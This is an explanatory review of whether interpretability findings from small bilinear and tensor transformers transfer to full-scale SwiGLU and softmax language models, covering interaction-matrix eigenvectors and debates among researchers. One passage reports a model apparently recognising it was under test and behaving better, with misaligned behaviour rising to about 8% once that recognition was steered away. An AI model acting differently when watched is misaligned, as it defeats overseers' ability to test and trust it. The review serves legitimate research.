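# Mechanistic interpretability of small bilinear and softmax transformers: which findings transfer to full-scale language models

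## What bilinear, softmax and SwiGLU models compute

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). Most of this work concerns large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the largest have more than a trillion weights, so many researchers train and study small transformers instead. Some also replace the parts that are hard to analyse with parts that linear algebra can handle. How much this work helps explain large models depends on which findings transfer, and that depends in part on what each kind of model computes.

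### Inside a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that much later interpretability work builds on. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result and adds it to the stream, so that x becomes x + layer(x). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one shows how strongly the first feeds into the second. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

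Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. A normalisation step usually comes before each layer. RMSNorm, the common choice today, keeps the layer's input at a steady size by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their equations, reasoning that all of it except one input-dependent scale factor can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

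An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The query and key matrices give a score for each pair of positions, i (the current one) and j (the same or an earlier one):

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik). In practice the model first divides the scores by a constant. The head then adds Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at position i. The query-key (QK) part determines which positions information comes from, and the output-value (OV) part determines what each position contributes. With A fixed, the head is a linear function of the stream, so all of its nonlinearity comes from the QK part and the softmax. The weights are positive and sum to one, so raising one score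 lowers all the other weights. Bilinear attention omits softmax and multiplies two score matrices element by element.

### Three MLP layers in one notation

The MLP layers that matter here are close relatives:

- ReLU MLP: D ReLU(Lx)
- bilinear layer: D(Lx ⊙ Rx)
- SwiGLU layer: D(Swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

Here x is the normalised stream at one position, L and R are matrices that map it to a wider hidden vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and D maps the result back to the width of the stream. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is smooth, close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In a SwiGLU layer, L is the gate and R is the linear branch. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers are both gated linear units (GLUs), which multiply two branches entry by entry.

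If L gives 2 and R gives 3 for one hidden unit, the bilinear unit outputs 6 and the SwiGLU unit about 5.3. If L gives −2 instead, the outputs are −6 and about −0.7. If L gives −2 and R gives −3, they are 6 and about 0.7. So the bilinear layer treats its two maps alike, whereas in SwiGLU the sign of the gate, L, largely determines whether the unit is on or off.

Without the Swish, the layer is much easier to write out. Hidden unit a of a bilinear layer computes Σ_jk L_aj R_ak x_j x_k, a weighted sum over pairs of inputs. The weights in this sum form a third-order tensor, B_ajk = L_aj R_ak. For any direction u in the layer's output, such as the direction for some token's logit, the output along u is xᵀQx, where the matrix Q is computed from u and the layer's weights alone. Because the same x appears on both sides of Q, only the symmetric part of Q, called the interaction matrix, affects the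 output. Suppose x has two coordinates, x₁ for "the last word was a negation" and x₂ for "the passage is a review". A unit whose L row is (1, 0) and whose R row is (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂, which is large only when both hold. Its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, split such matrices into eigenvectors to find the input directions that matter most.

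SwiGLU layers have no exact equivalent. One can stack the three weight matrices of a gated layer into a three-way array, but the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that this array only stores the weights and does not correspond to any operation the model performs.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A layer's equations are written in terms of vector coordinates, and single coordinates rarely mean anything to a person. Researchers instead look for features, which are properties of the input (such as "the current word is a negation") that the model represents, usually as directions in its activations. A model with two dimensions can hold two features at right angles without interference. It can also hold three, 120 degrees apart, but then activity along one registers as −½ along each of the others. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called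 superposition, and it causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Most researchers believe that language models rely on it heavily.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for undoing superposition. Researchers train this separate network on the activations x of the model they are studying. It computes a long list of coefficients z = ReLU(Ex + b) and reconstructs x as Fz, a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary F. The training objective penalises both reconstruction error and active coefficients, so that only a few coefficients are active for any one input. If the method works, one column of F is the negation direction. A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with it and trace the connections from input features to output features, which an SAE alone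 does not provide.

A circuit is a set of components and their connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In a small language model with bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that flips the sentiment of the predicted next token when the current token is "not". Testing such a claim requires a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the model during a run and observing the output. Here, one would set the coefficient of the "not" feature to zero without changing the text. If the description of the circuit is right, the model should continue as though the word were missing. If the output stays the same, the prediction does not depend on the feature, though the feature may still be present in the activations.

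### Small models and the appeal of bilinear layers

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", by Elhage and colleagues, studies the simplest transformers in the literature, attention-only models with no MLPs and at most two layers. A one-layer model is equivalent to a table of which token follows which, plus a table of "skip-trigrams", which are patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. The form of the weights implies a characteristic mistake. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK part depends only on the first two tokens and its OV part only on the first and third. In two-layer models, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads, and induction heads appear, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.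 Elhage and colleagues concede that even the one-layer model is understood only in the way one understands a large database. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's expanded OV matrix has some 2.5 billion entries.

Other researchers keep the MLPs and simplify the data. Models with a few million parameters learn to write fluent text from TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories that use a small child's vocabulary. Some researchers simplify further and train a model on a single task, such as modular addition or recognizing handwritten digits, so that they know the right answer and sometimes which algorithm to look for.

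The attention-only work left out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. Lee Sharkey, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a way around this problem in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). He observed that a bilinear layer, although nonlinear, can be written with linear operations and a third-order tensor, so it fits into the equations that Elhage and colleagues had set up for attention.

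He worked this out for a one-layer transformer. Each token can reach the bilinear layer directly or through an attention head, and the layer has two input maps, L and R. Multiplying out gives four groups of terms: direct into both maps, through a head into L and direct into R, the reverse, and through heads into both. Each term is a product of weight matrices and can be inspected separately. But the attention patterns still come from a softmax, so the expression is a polynomial in the tokens only when those patterns are held fixed. In tensor transformers the attention is bilinear too, so the expression is a polynomial without fixing the patterns.

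Sharkey's larger claim is about how a layer builds new features from old ones. The hidden vector can be written as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where Wx is a default output and m(x) rescales each unit. In a ReLU MLP, m(x) is 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off, and in general we can only find out which units are on by running the layer. Sharkey calls this circular, because m(x) was supposed to explain the output. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Lx, a linear function of the input, and every output feature is a sum of contributions from pairs of input features. (In a SwiGLU layer, m(x) is Swish(Lx), which is nearly linear where the gate is strongly positive and nearly zero where it is strongly negative.) If networks represent exponentially many features, nobody will ever list them all, but we might still understand the smaller set of parts from which a bilinear layer builds them. Sharkey rightly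 marks this part of the note as more speculative than the algebra, which doesn't guarantee that the parts will be few or readable.

These findings matter for language models because bilinear layers performed nearly as well as SwiGLU layers in two comparisons. Noam Shazeer's 2020 comparison of GLU variants found bilinear layers at least as good per parameter as ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Sharkey noted that those models had about 120 million parameters and that he knew of no test at larger sizes. Pearce and colleagues later found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers reached equal loss given equal training time, and that bilinear layers did marginally worse given equal data.

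### What full-scale models contain

Full-scale models nevertheless use SwiGLU. Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, three families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), all have SwiGLU layers, RMSNorm and softmax attention. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes gated layers with an activation function as the default in deployed models, and concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a model from scratch.

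Researchers only partly understand why gating helps. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed two-layer networks in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, using a regime where training behaves like a linear problem. Training speed then depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix. For n random training examples with d input dimensions, that ratio scales as n/d for a ReLU network and as n/d² for the gated version, so the gated network trains faster. In experiments that included GPT-2, gating hardly changed the gap between training loss and test loss. The theorem covers a ReLU gate rather than Swish, but the improvement comes from multiplying by a second linear map, which the bilinear layer also does. This is mild evidence that much of the benefit of SwiGLU and bilinear layers has the same source, but it doesn't show whether they learn the same features.

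The 2026 models are more complicated, and attention has changed the most. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their MLPs are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds several hundred small SwiGLU networks, and a router picks six of them for each token, in addition to one that is always active. To keep training stable, the developers clamp the linear branch to the range from −10 to 10 and cap the gate at 10. They also ask hardware designers to plan for a replacement for SwiGLU that needs less compute, with no exponentials or division. A ReLU gate would meet that description, and a bilinear layer would need even less compute because it has no activation function.

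DeepSeek-V4 still uses softmax, though mostly not over single tokens. Some of its attention layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, score the entries with a separate small network, and run softmax only over the 512 highest-scoring ones (1,024 in the larger model). Other layers merge 128 tokens at a time and keep all the entries. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The model applies RMSNorm to the queries and entries before computing attention scores, and each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so the head's attention weights can sum to much less than one. Descriptions of a small model's head as attending to one particular earlier token have no direct counterpart in layers whose distant entries each stand for 128 tokens.

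DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual stream, keeping four parallel copies and mixing them at every layer with coefficients that depend on the input. Layers still add their outputs to the stream, but a virtual weight between two distant layers is no longer a fixed product of two matrices, because the mixing between them varies with the text. The successor described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the experts, the widened stream and a form of compressed sparse attention, and divides its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder.

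Other developers have removed softmax from most of their attention layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. A delta layer does not compare the current token with each earlier one. It carries a matrix S of fixed size from token to token, and at each step it looks up what S currently returns for the new key, compares that with the new value, and writes the difference back:

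S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Here k and v are the new key and value, and β is a step size. Before the update, the layer shrinks each row of S at its own rate so that old content fades. Qwen3-Next uses a close relative, Gated DeltaNet, which has one rate per head. *CRANE* (2026), a paper on editing the weights of code-writing models, lists both full-attention and linear-attention parts in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, alongside experts with the three matrices of a gated MLP. *Kimi K3* (2026), on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, names Kimi Delta Attention as one of the model's two foundational components. Full-scale models can therefore use softmax attention in only some of their layers. The layers that replace it have no softmax in the read-out, but they differ from bilinear attention because they compress the past into a state that bilinear attention does not have.

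OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the layer types of their flagship models, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and size from its 2023 technical report. Outsiders can therefore test claims about transfer only on open-weight models. When a closed laboratory reports interpretability results on its own models, readers usually cannot tell which types of MLP and attention layers those models use.

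### Grades of transfer, and two gaps

"Transfer" can mean at least three things, which copying heads can illustrate. For each head of a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the path from input token to logit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding, and computed the eigenvalues of the product. Positive eigenvalues suggest that the head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying.

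Transfer of method means that the procedure can be run on the other model. The eigenvalue calculation can be run on any softmax head with an ordinary OV part. The full matrix is enormous, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only as large as the head's dimension. Transfer of structure means that the procedure finds the same kind of thing. Elhage and colleagues already saw some differences in slightly larger models, where they often found heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of single tokens. Testing for transfer of mechanism requires an intervention. Removing the head while the model processes a repeated phrase should lower the probability of the repeated token. Finding the same structure does not guarantee this result because, as Elhage and colleagues warn, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower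 the score of some tokens that it is supposed to copy.

A finding can also transfer when the method behind it does not. No one can compute an exact interaction matrix for a SwiGLU layer, but a SwiGLU model may well contain the same negation mechanism that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear model. Researchers would have to find it by another method.

A finding from a small model can fail to transfer because the large model has a different architecture or because it is bigger and trained on more data. Discussions of the subject often conflate these causes. The architectures can differ in their MLPs (bilinear or SwiGLU), attention (bilinear or softmax) and residual streams (plain or widened). As for size and data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, about 400 times the total in a 120-million-parameter model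 from Shazeer's comparison. A small SwiGLU model has the same type of MLP as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but may still lack most of its features and circuits because it didn't have the capacity or data to learn them.

The effects of architecture and scale need separate experiments. Researchers can measure the effect of architecture by training two models of the same size on the same text, with only one layer type changed, and the effect of scale by training models of several sizes with the same architecture. If a researcher looks in DeepSeek-V4 for a result from a two-layer bilinear transformer and doesn't find it, they can't tell whether the difference in architecture or in scale is responsible.

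## Three views on whether small-model findings transfer

Researchers disagree about how much these differences in architecture and scale matter. Some expect most findings from bilinear models to carry over because the layers are so similar. Others think bilinear models are worth studying even if nothing carries over. A third group would rather study full-scale models directly. The first two views are compatible, and Logan Riggs, an independent researcher who trains tensor transformers, holds both.

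### Bilinear models as close variants

Riggs recommends tensor transformers to anyone who works on models with under a billion parameters. He answers the objection that these aren't "real" models by saying that the bilinear layer's formula is the same as that of the SwiGLU layers in current full-scale models, except that it lacks the Swish. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, has neither kind of layer, because its MLPs have one input map followed by an activation function. The MLPs of a small bilinear transformer are therefore more like those of a current full-scale model than GPT-2's are.

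Bilinear and SwiGLU layers both multiply two maps of the same input, so their output can grow faster than a ReLU MLP's. When the input to a ReLU MLP changes, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, and the smallest such multiple is the layer's Lipschitz constant. A bilinear layer has no such constant, because doubling the input quadruples the output. A SwiGLU layer behaves in nearly the same way where its gate is strongly positive. Researchers have fine-tuned models to work without normalisation, which makes them easier to analyse, but only models whose MLPs have a single input map. Riggs warns that this may fail for layers whose output can grow so fast. DeepSeek-V4 complicates the argument because it clamps the branches of its SwiGLU layers, which gives them a Lipschitz constant.

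Bilinear and SwiGLU layers also treat signs in partly the same way. Each hidden unit multiplies one column of D by the product of two numbers. It adds the column to the output if the numbers have the same sign and subtracts it if they have opposite signs, so one unit can store two mutually exclusive properties, such as singular and plural, in opposite directions. A ReLU unit can only add its column. In a SwiGLU unit, however, a negative gate nearly switches the unit off, so in practice the sign of the linear branch alone determines whether the column is added or subtracted.

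Riggs expects larger differences in attention than in the MLP. Softmax produces sparse attention patterns, with most of the weight on a few tokens. Bilinear attention produces denser patterns, which he thinks are better suited to games such as chess and Othello. Riggs also notes in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) that bilinear attention is less expressive. He is less worried about the other parts of a modern transformer. RMSNorm and the residual stream can be written as tensor networks, meaning large tensors expressed as products of smaller ones. Mixtures of experts can't, but he thinks they only somewhat increase the number of paths a researcher has to analyse.

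Pearce and colleagues call bilinear layers an "interpretable drop-in replacement" for current activation functions. This claim is about training a new model with bilinear layers, and it doesn't imply that the eigenvectors of those layers describe a SwiGLU model. One of their tests is relevant to transfer. A public challenge asked researchers to find the rule by which an image classifier labelled handwritten digits. Their method did not work on the challenge's own network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. Its top eigenvector, computed from the weights alone, revealed the rule, which was to answer "true" if the image resembled one particular "1" or the photographic negative of it. But that rule had generated the labels, so any accurate network had to compute something close to it. Predicting text has no such single rule, and two language models can reach the same loss by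 different mechanisms.

### Bilinear models as test beds and replacements

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe a field divided between post-hoc and intrinsic paradigms. Researchers in the first believe they can explain black-box models after training, while those in the second believe they can explain only models designed to be explainable. Someone who accepts the intrinsic paradigm has a reason to study bilinear models whether or not the findings transfer.

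Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a way to tell from the weights alone whether two tensor-based models compute the same function. They concede that the method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures, because the algebra doesn't work with non-polynomial nonlinearities such as softmax and Swish, especially for mechanisms that span several layers. They write that this restriction would matter most if tensor-based models performed worse than standard ones, leaving no reason to adopt them. Even then, they would defend these models as test beds, because the models are complex enough to be interesting and still allow exact analysis. Researchers can check a simplified description of a tensor transformer against the function the model computes on all inputs, rather than only on the inputs they happen to try, as with an ordinary transformer.

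Riggs (2026), in *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes*, argues that the bottleneck is conceptual. Tensor networks let researchers write down any computation exactly, but nobody yet knows how to define simplicity, a feature or a circuit. He thinks a researcher who can't solve a task on a tensor transformer, the easier case, is confused about something fundamental, and that a harder architecture won't help. He gives tensor networks a 40% chance of fully solving interpretability and is very pessimistic about doing so in time without them.

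Riggs's own limited progress is a reason to doubt the 40%. He reports that reverse-engineering a language task, and even some toy algorithmic tasks, is still very hard on tensor networks, and that he cannot yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters). In the online discussion of *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a commenter asked which meaningful parts one might extract from the tensors, and was told that finding any such decomposition had been a long struggle. One existing method reduces the number of components in each layer but leaves them densely connected to those in the next, so later features remain hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues had much the same problem with their one-layer model.

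If someone solves the problem, Riggs proposes using general black-box models where failure does little harm, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and narrow, interpretable models for power grids, banking systems and medical diagnosis. Narrow models are small (he puts medical-imaging networks at roughly 10 to 150 million parameters), so making them interpretable might be practical even if it increased training time tenfold. Developers could train such models directly or distil them from a large model by training the small one to imitate the large one on a single task.

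A working example would also give regulators something to require. In 1987 the American College of Radiology began voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Riggs says only half of providers applied and half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. The analogy depends on a better product already existing, and Riggs accepts that he can't yet present tensor transformers as a safe alternative.

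*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed replacement so far, Steerling-8B, which does not depend on bilinear layers. It is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs, and it learns to fill in masked tokens. Between the transformer and the final layer, the developers inserted a module that represents the text in terms of concepts. The training data are labeled for more than 33,000 concepts, and the model can also represent information that the labels miss. The logit of each output token is then an exact sum of contributions, and a user can raise or lower a concept to change the output.

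The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale, while the concepts became easier to predict and better aligned with their labels. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These results come from the company that built the model, which also defined the interpretability metrics. The exact sum also covers only the last step, from concepts to logits, and the transformer that computes the concepts is as hard to reverse-engineer as before. The results still weaken one of the main objections to replacement, the assumption that interpretable models must fall further behind as they grow.

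### Full-scale models first

The best-known case against relying on small models comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025 its leader, Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. It also thought most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters, such as large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. The team believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive fairly soon, so it wanted research that would help with the first dangerous systems.

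*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting in settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It excludes toy models and GPT-2 Small because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that great projects exist in those settings but holds them to a higher standard. It also notes that much interpretability work fails to transfer anyway, and recommends topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, which researchers first studied closely in toy models.

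Riggs's comparison of formulas addresses part of this complaint. A bilinear model avoids any quirks caused by GPT-2's type of MLP, but it may still have quirks caused by its small size, which the formulas don't address.

The team proposes proxy tasks as a remedy, meaning measurable tests that stand in for real safety problems. The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better on this task than simple steering. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found that they could be scaled to frontier models, so the method transferred in the sense used here.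 But the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs explained a model in a usable way until it tried them on concrete tasks, where the results were often poor.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He expects AGI to look very different from current models. Methods that work for unknown reasons may then stop working without warning, while an understanding of why a method works is more likely to carry over. The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. Much of the dispute depends on these forecasts. If Gao is right, today's full-scale models are also only proxies for the systems that matter, and their advantage over small models shrinks.

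Gao thinks that building an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, GPT-2's smaller predecessor, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, even if the method used to build the smaller model could not scale. He reports that circuits in models trained for simplicity are far smaller than one that other researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models while the other researchers explained an existing one. He guesses that the technique can transfer to existing models.

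A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible, because large models learn more detail about the world than any person can hold. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This objection applies less to Riggs's narrow models, which have less to learn about the world.

Others object to how the pragmatists evaluate methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that interpretability methods take extra effort and must compete on proxy tasks with simpler methods that don't examine the model's internals, so the ones that survive are those that win, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to predict the effect of an intervention before making it. This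 test can be applied to models of any size, but when a claim about a small bilinear model passes, the result supports the claim only for that model.

### The disputed questions

The three views differ on five questions about small and full-scale models. The table includes Riggs's prediction of a larger difference in attention, the barrier to analysing ordinary networks across layers that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe, and the DeepMind team's claim that superposition has lasting relevance. Most of the other entries are inferences from each side's arguments.

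| Question | Close variants | Test beds and replacements | Full-scale models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: does Swish change what an MLP computes? | Only a little. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers trained on the same text should learn similar mechanisms. | The answer matters little, provided that models perform nearly as well without Swish. | Agreement between two small models is weak evidence about a large one. |
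| Softmax: does bilinear attention work in the same way? | Less so than the MLP. Bilinear patterns should be denser, and some softmax heads may have no counterpart. | Bilinear attention only has to perform well enough on the intended task. | Small models of either kind may mislead, since many full-scale models now compress or replace softmax attention. |
| Features: do the same ones appear? | Mostly, in models of similar size and training. | Researchers should eventually be able to define and find features from a tensor transformer's weights. | Superposition carries over. Particular features may not, and a decomposition that runs on a large model may still be of little use. |
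| Circuits: do they persist? | The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found should have a counterpart in a SwiGLU model of similar size. | Circuits in narrow models can become complete enough to support guarantees. | Large models have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics that small circuits leave out. |
| Depth: can anyone analyse a whole network? | An analysis of a tensor transformer should hold approximately for its SwiGLU and softmax relative. | Yes for tensor transformers, but not for ordinary ones. | Near-complete reverse-engineering of full-scale models will stay out of reach for now, and safety work can do without it. |

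The close-variant view could be right that a bilinear layer closely approximates a single SwiGLU layer, but wrong that the approximation holds across a deep model. If every SwiGLU layer is replaced this way, a small error in one layer gives the next a slightly wrong input, and that layer adds its own error. Whether these errors fade or build up over dozens of layers has to be measured. The test-bed view avoids this risk because its predictions are about tensor transformers themselves. Continued failure to find meaningful parts in those models would count against it, since all their weights can be analyzed exactly.

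## What the weights of bilinear models reveal

Most of the findings whose transfer is in dispute come from a paper on bilinear MLPs that Pearce and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), applies the same method to smaller models. In both, the researchers choose a direction in the output of a trained bilinear layer and work out from the weights which input directions drive it. They do this without running the model on any data, and for a single layer the answer is exact.

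### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Let u be the chosen direction and let w = Dᵀu, so that w_a is the strength with which hidden unit a pushes the output along u. If L_a and R_a are the rows of L and R that feed unit a, the output along u is

u · D(Lx ⊙ Rx) = Σ_a w_a (L_a x)(R_a x) = xᵀ (Σ_a w_a L_aᵀ R_a) x = xᵀQx

Q has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, and its entry Q_jk is the weight on the product x_j x_k.

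Q is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), and only the symmetric part affects the output. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx. Since Aᵀ = −A, that transpose is also −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx must be zero. The symmetric part is called the interaction matrix, and Q refers to it from here on.

Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues λ_i, and their eigenvectors v_i can be chosen to have length one and to be at right angles to each other. This gives

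Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ, and so xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

The output along u is a sum of terms that each depend on the input's projection onto one eigenvector v_i. A term can only raise the output if its eigenvalue is positive and can only lower it if its eigenvalue is negative. Because the projection is squared, v_i and −v_i are interchangeable.

A researcher can then keep the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign) and drop the rest. The error on any input is at most the largest dropped eigenvalue times |x|². Pearce and colleagues hope that such bounds could support safety guarantees, because they hold even for untested inputs. But the bounds may be loose. Before applying its learned constants, RMSNorm fixes |x|² at the number of dimensions, so in a model with 512 dimensions the bound is 512 times the largest dropped eigenvalue.

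The algebra of a bilinear layer allows many large eigenvalues. Each hidden unit contributes a matrix with at most two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative, but the sum over 2,048 hidden units can easily have 512 large ones. If a trained layer has only a few, that structure comes from training.

### An AND gate from two eigenvectors

The unit from the earlier example, which outputs x₁x₂, has an interaction matrix with eigenvalues +½, along (1, 1)/√2, and −½, along (1, −1)/√2. Written out, the decomposition is

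x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For the input (1, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), both terms are ¼ and cancel, so the output is 0. The unit is therefore an AND gate on inputs of 0 and 1.

Each eigenvector mixes x₁ and x₂, and the first responds to either input alone. The unit computes AND because the second eigenvector cancels that response when only one input is active. Someone who looked only at the top eigenvector would therefore misread the unit as responding to either input alone.

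The gate also outputs 1 for (−1, −1), because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. Adding biases b and c to the two maps fixes this:

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = Lx ⊙ Rx + c ⊙ Lx + b ⊙ Rx + b ⊙ c

Biases add terms that are linear or constant in x, but the expression is still a quadratic form if one appends a constant 1 to the input. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of their language models because performance did not suffer without them. They did need biases for the digit-labelling challenge described earlier, in which the network had to compare a similarity score with a threshold.

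### Handwritten digits

The first tests used MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear classification head, so each digit's row in the head gives an output direction. Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for each digit and projected them back through the embedding to view them as images.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. The top positive eigenvector for a digit usually resembled either a typical example of that digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors responded to shapes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right, and could decide the classification. One badly drawn 5 activated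 the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

The top eigenvectors were also stable across training runs of networks of the same size, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Similarities were higher in larger networks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues had reported a drop of less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit.

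They also compared networks of different widths, which bears more directly on transfer. The top five or so eigenvectors had a similarity of around 0.9 across networks with 300 dimensions, but the best matches in a network with 30 dimensions reached only 0.5 to 0.6. Eigenvectors with similarities that low can still look alike to a person, but a tenfold change in width weakened the match considerably, even with the same architecture and the same easy task.

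Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors influence the network's decisions by building adversarial masks, faint patterns that make it misread an image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so a pattern along one also activates others. To avoid this, the researchers used the pseudoinverse of a set of top eigenvectors, which gives, for each eigenvector, a pattern that activates it and no others in the set. Masks built for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network misread more images as 3. The researchers designed the masks without any training or running the network. The experiment intervenes on the input rather than on the layer itself.

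When a researcher has no output direction in mind, a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) can supply some. In its simplest form, one flattens the third-order tensor B into a matrix with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each pair of input coordinates, and takes an ordinary singular value decomposition:

B = Σ_i σ_i u_i ⊗ Q_i

Each HOSVD term pairs an output direction u_i with an interaction matrix Q_i, and the singular values σ_i rank the pairs by importance. In an MNIST network, the top direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions more interpretable than the digits themselves. They expect HOSVD to be more useful, but also to require more computation,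 in models with many possible outputs, such as language models.

MNIST is an easy test because, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, linear models can solve it. They instead used photographs of house numbers, on which a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy. The readable eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues found also depended on adding random noise to the images during training. Without it, the eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. The eigenvectors can therefore help diagnose a network, but a bilinear layer doesn't produce clean ones by itself. The training settings that Pearce and colleagues list for their language models include no such noise.

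### Reading token interactions in one layer

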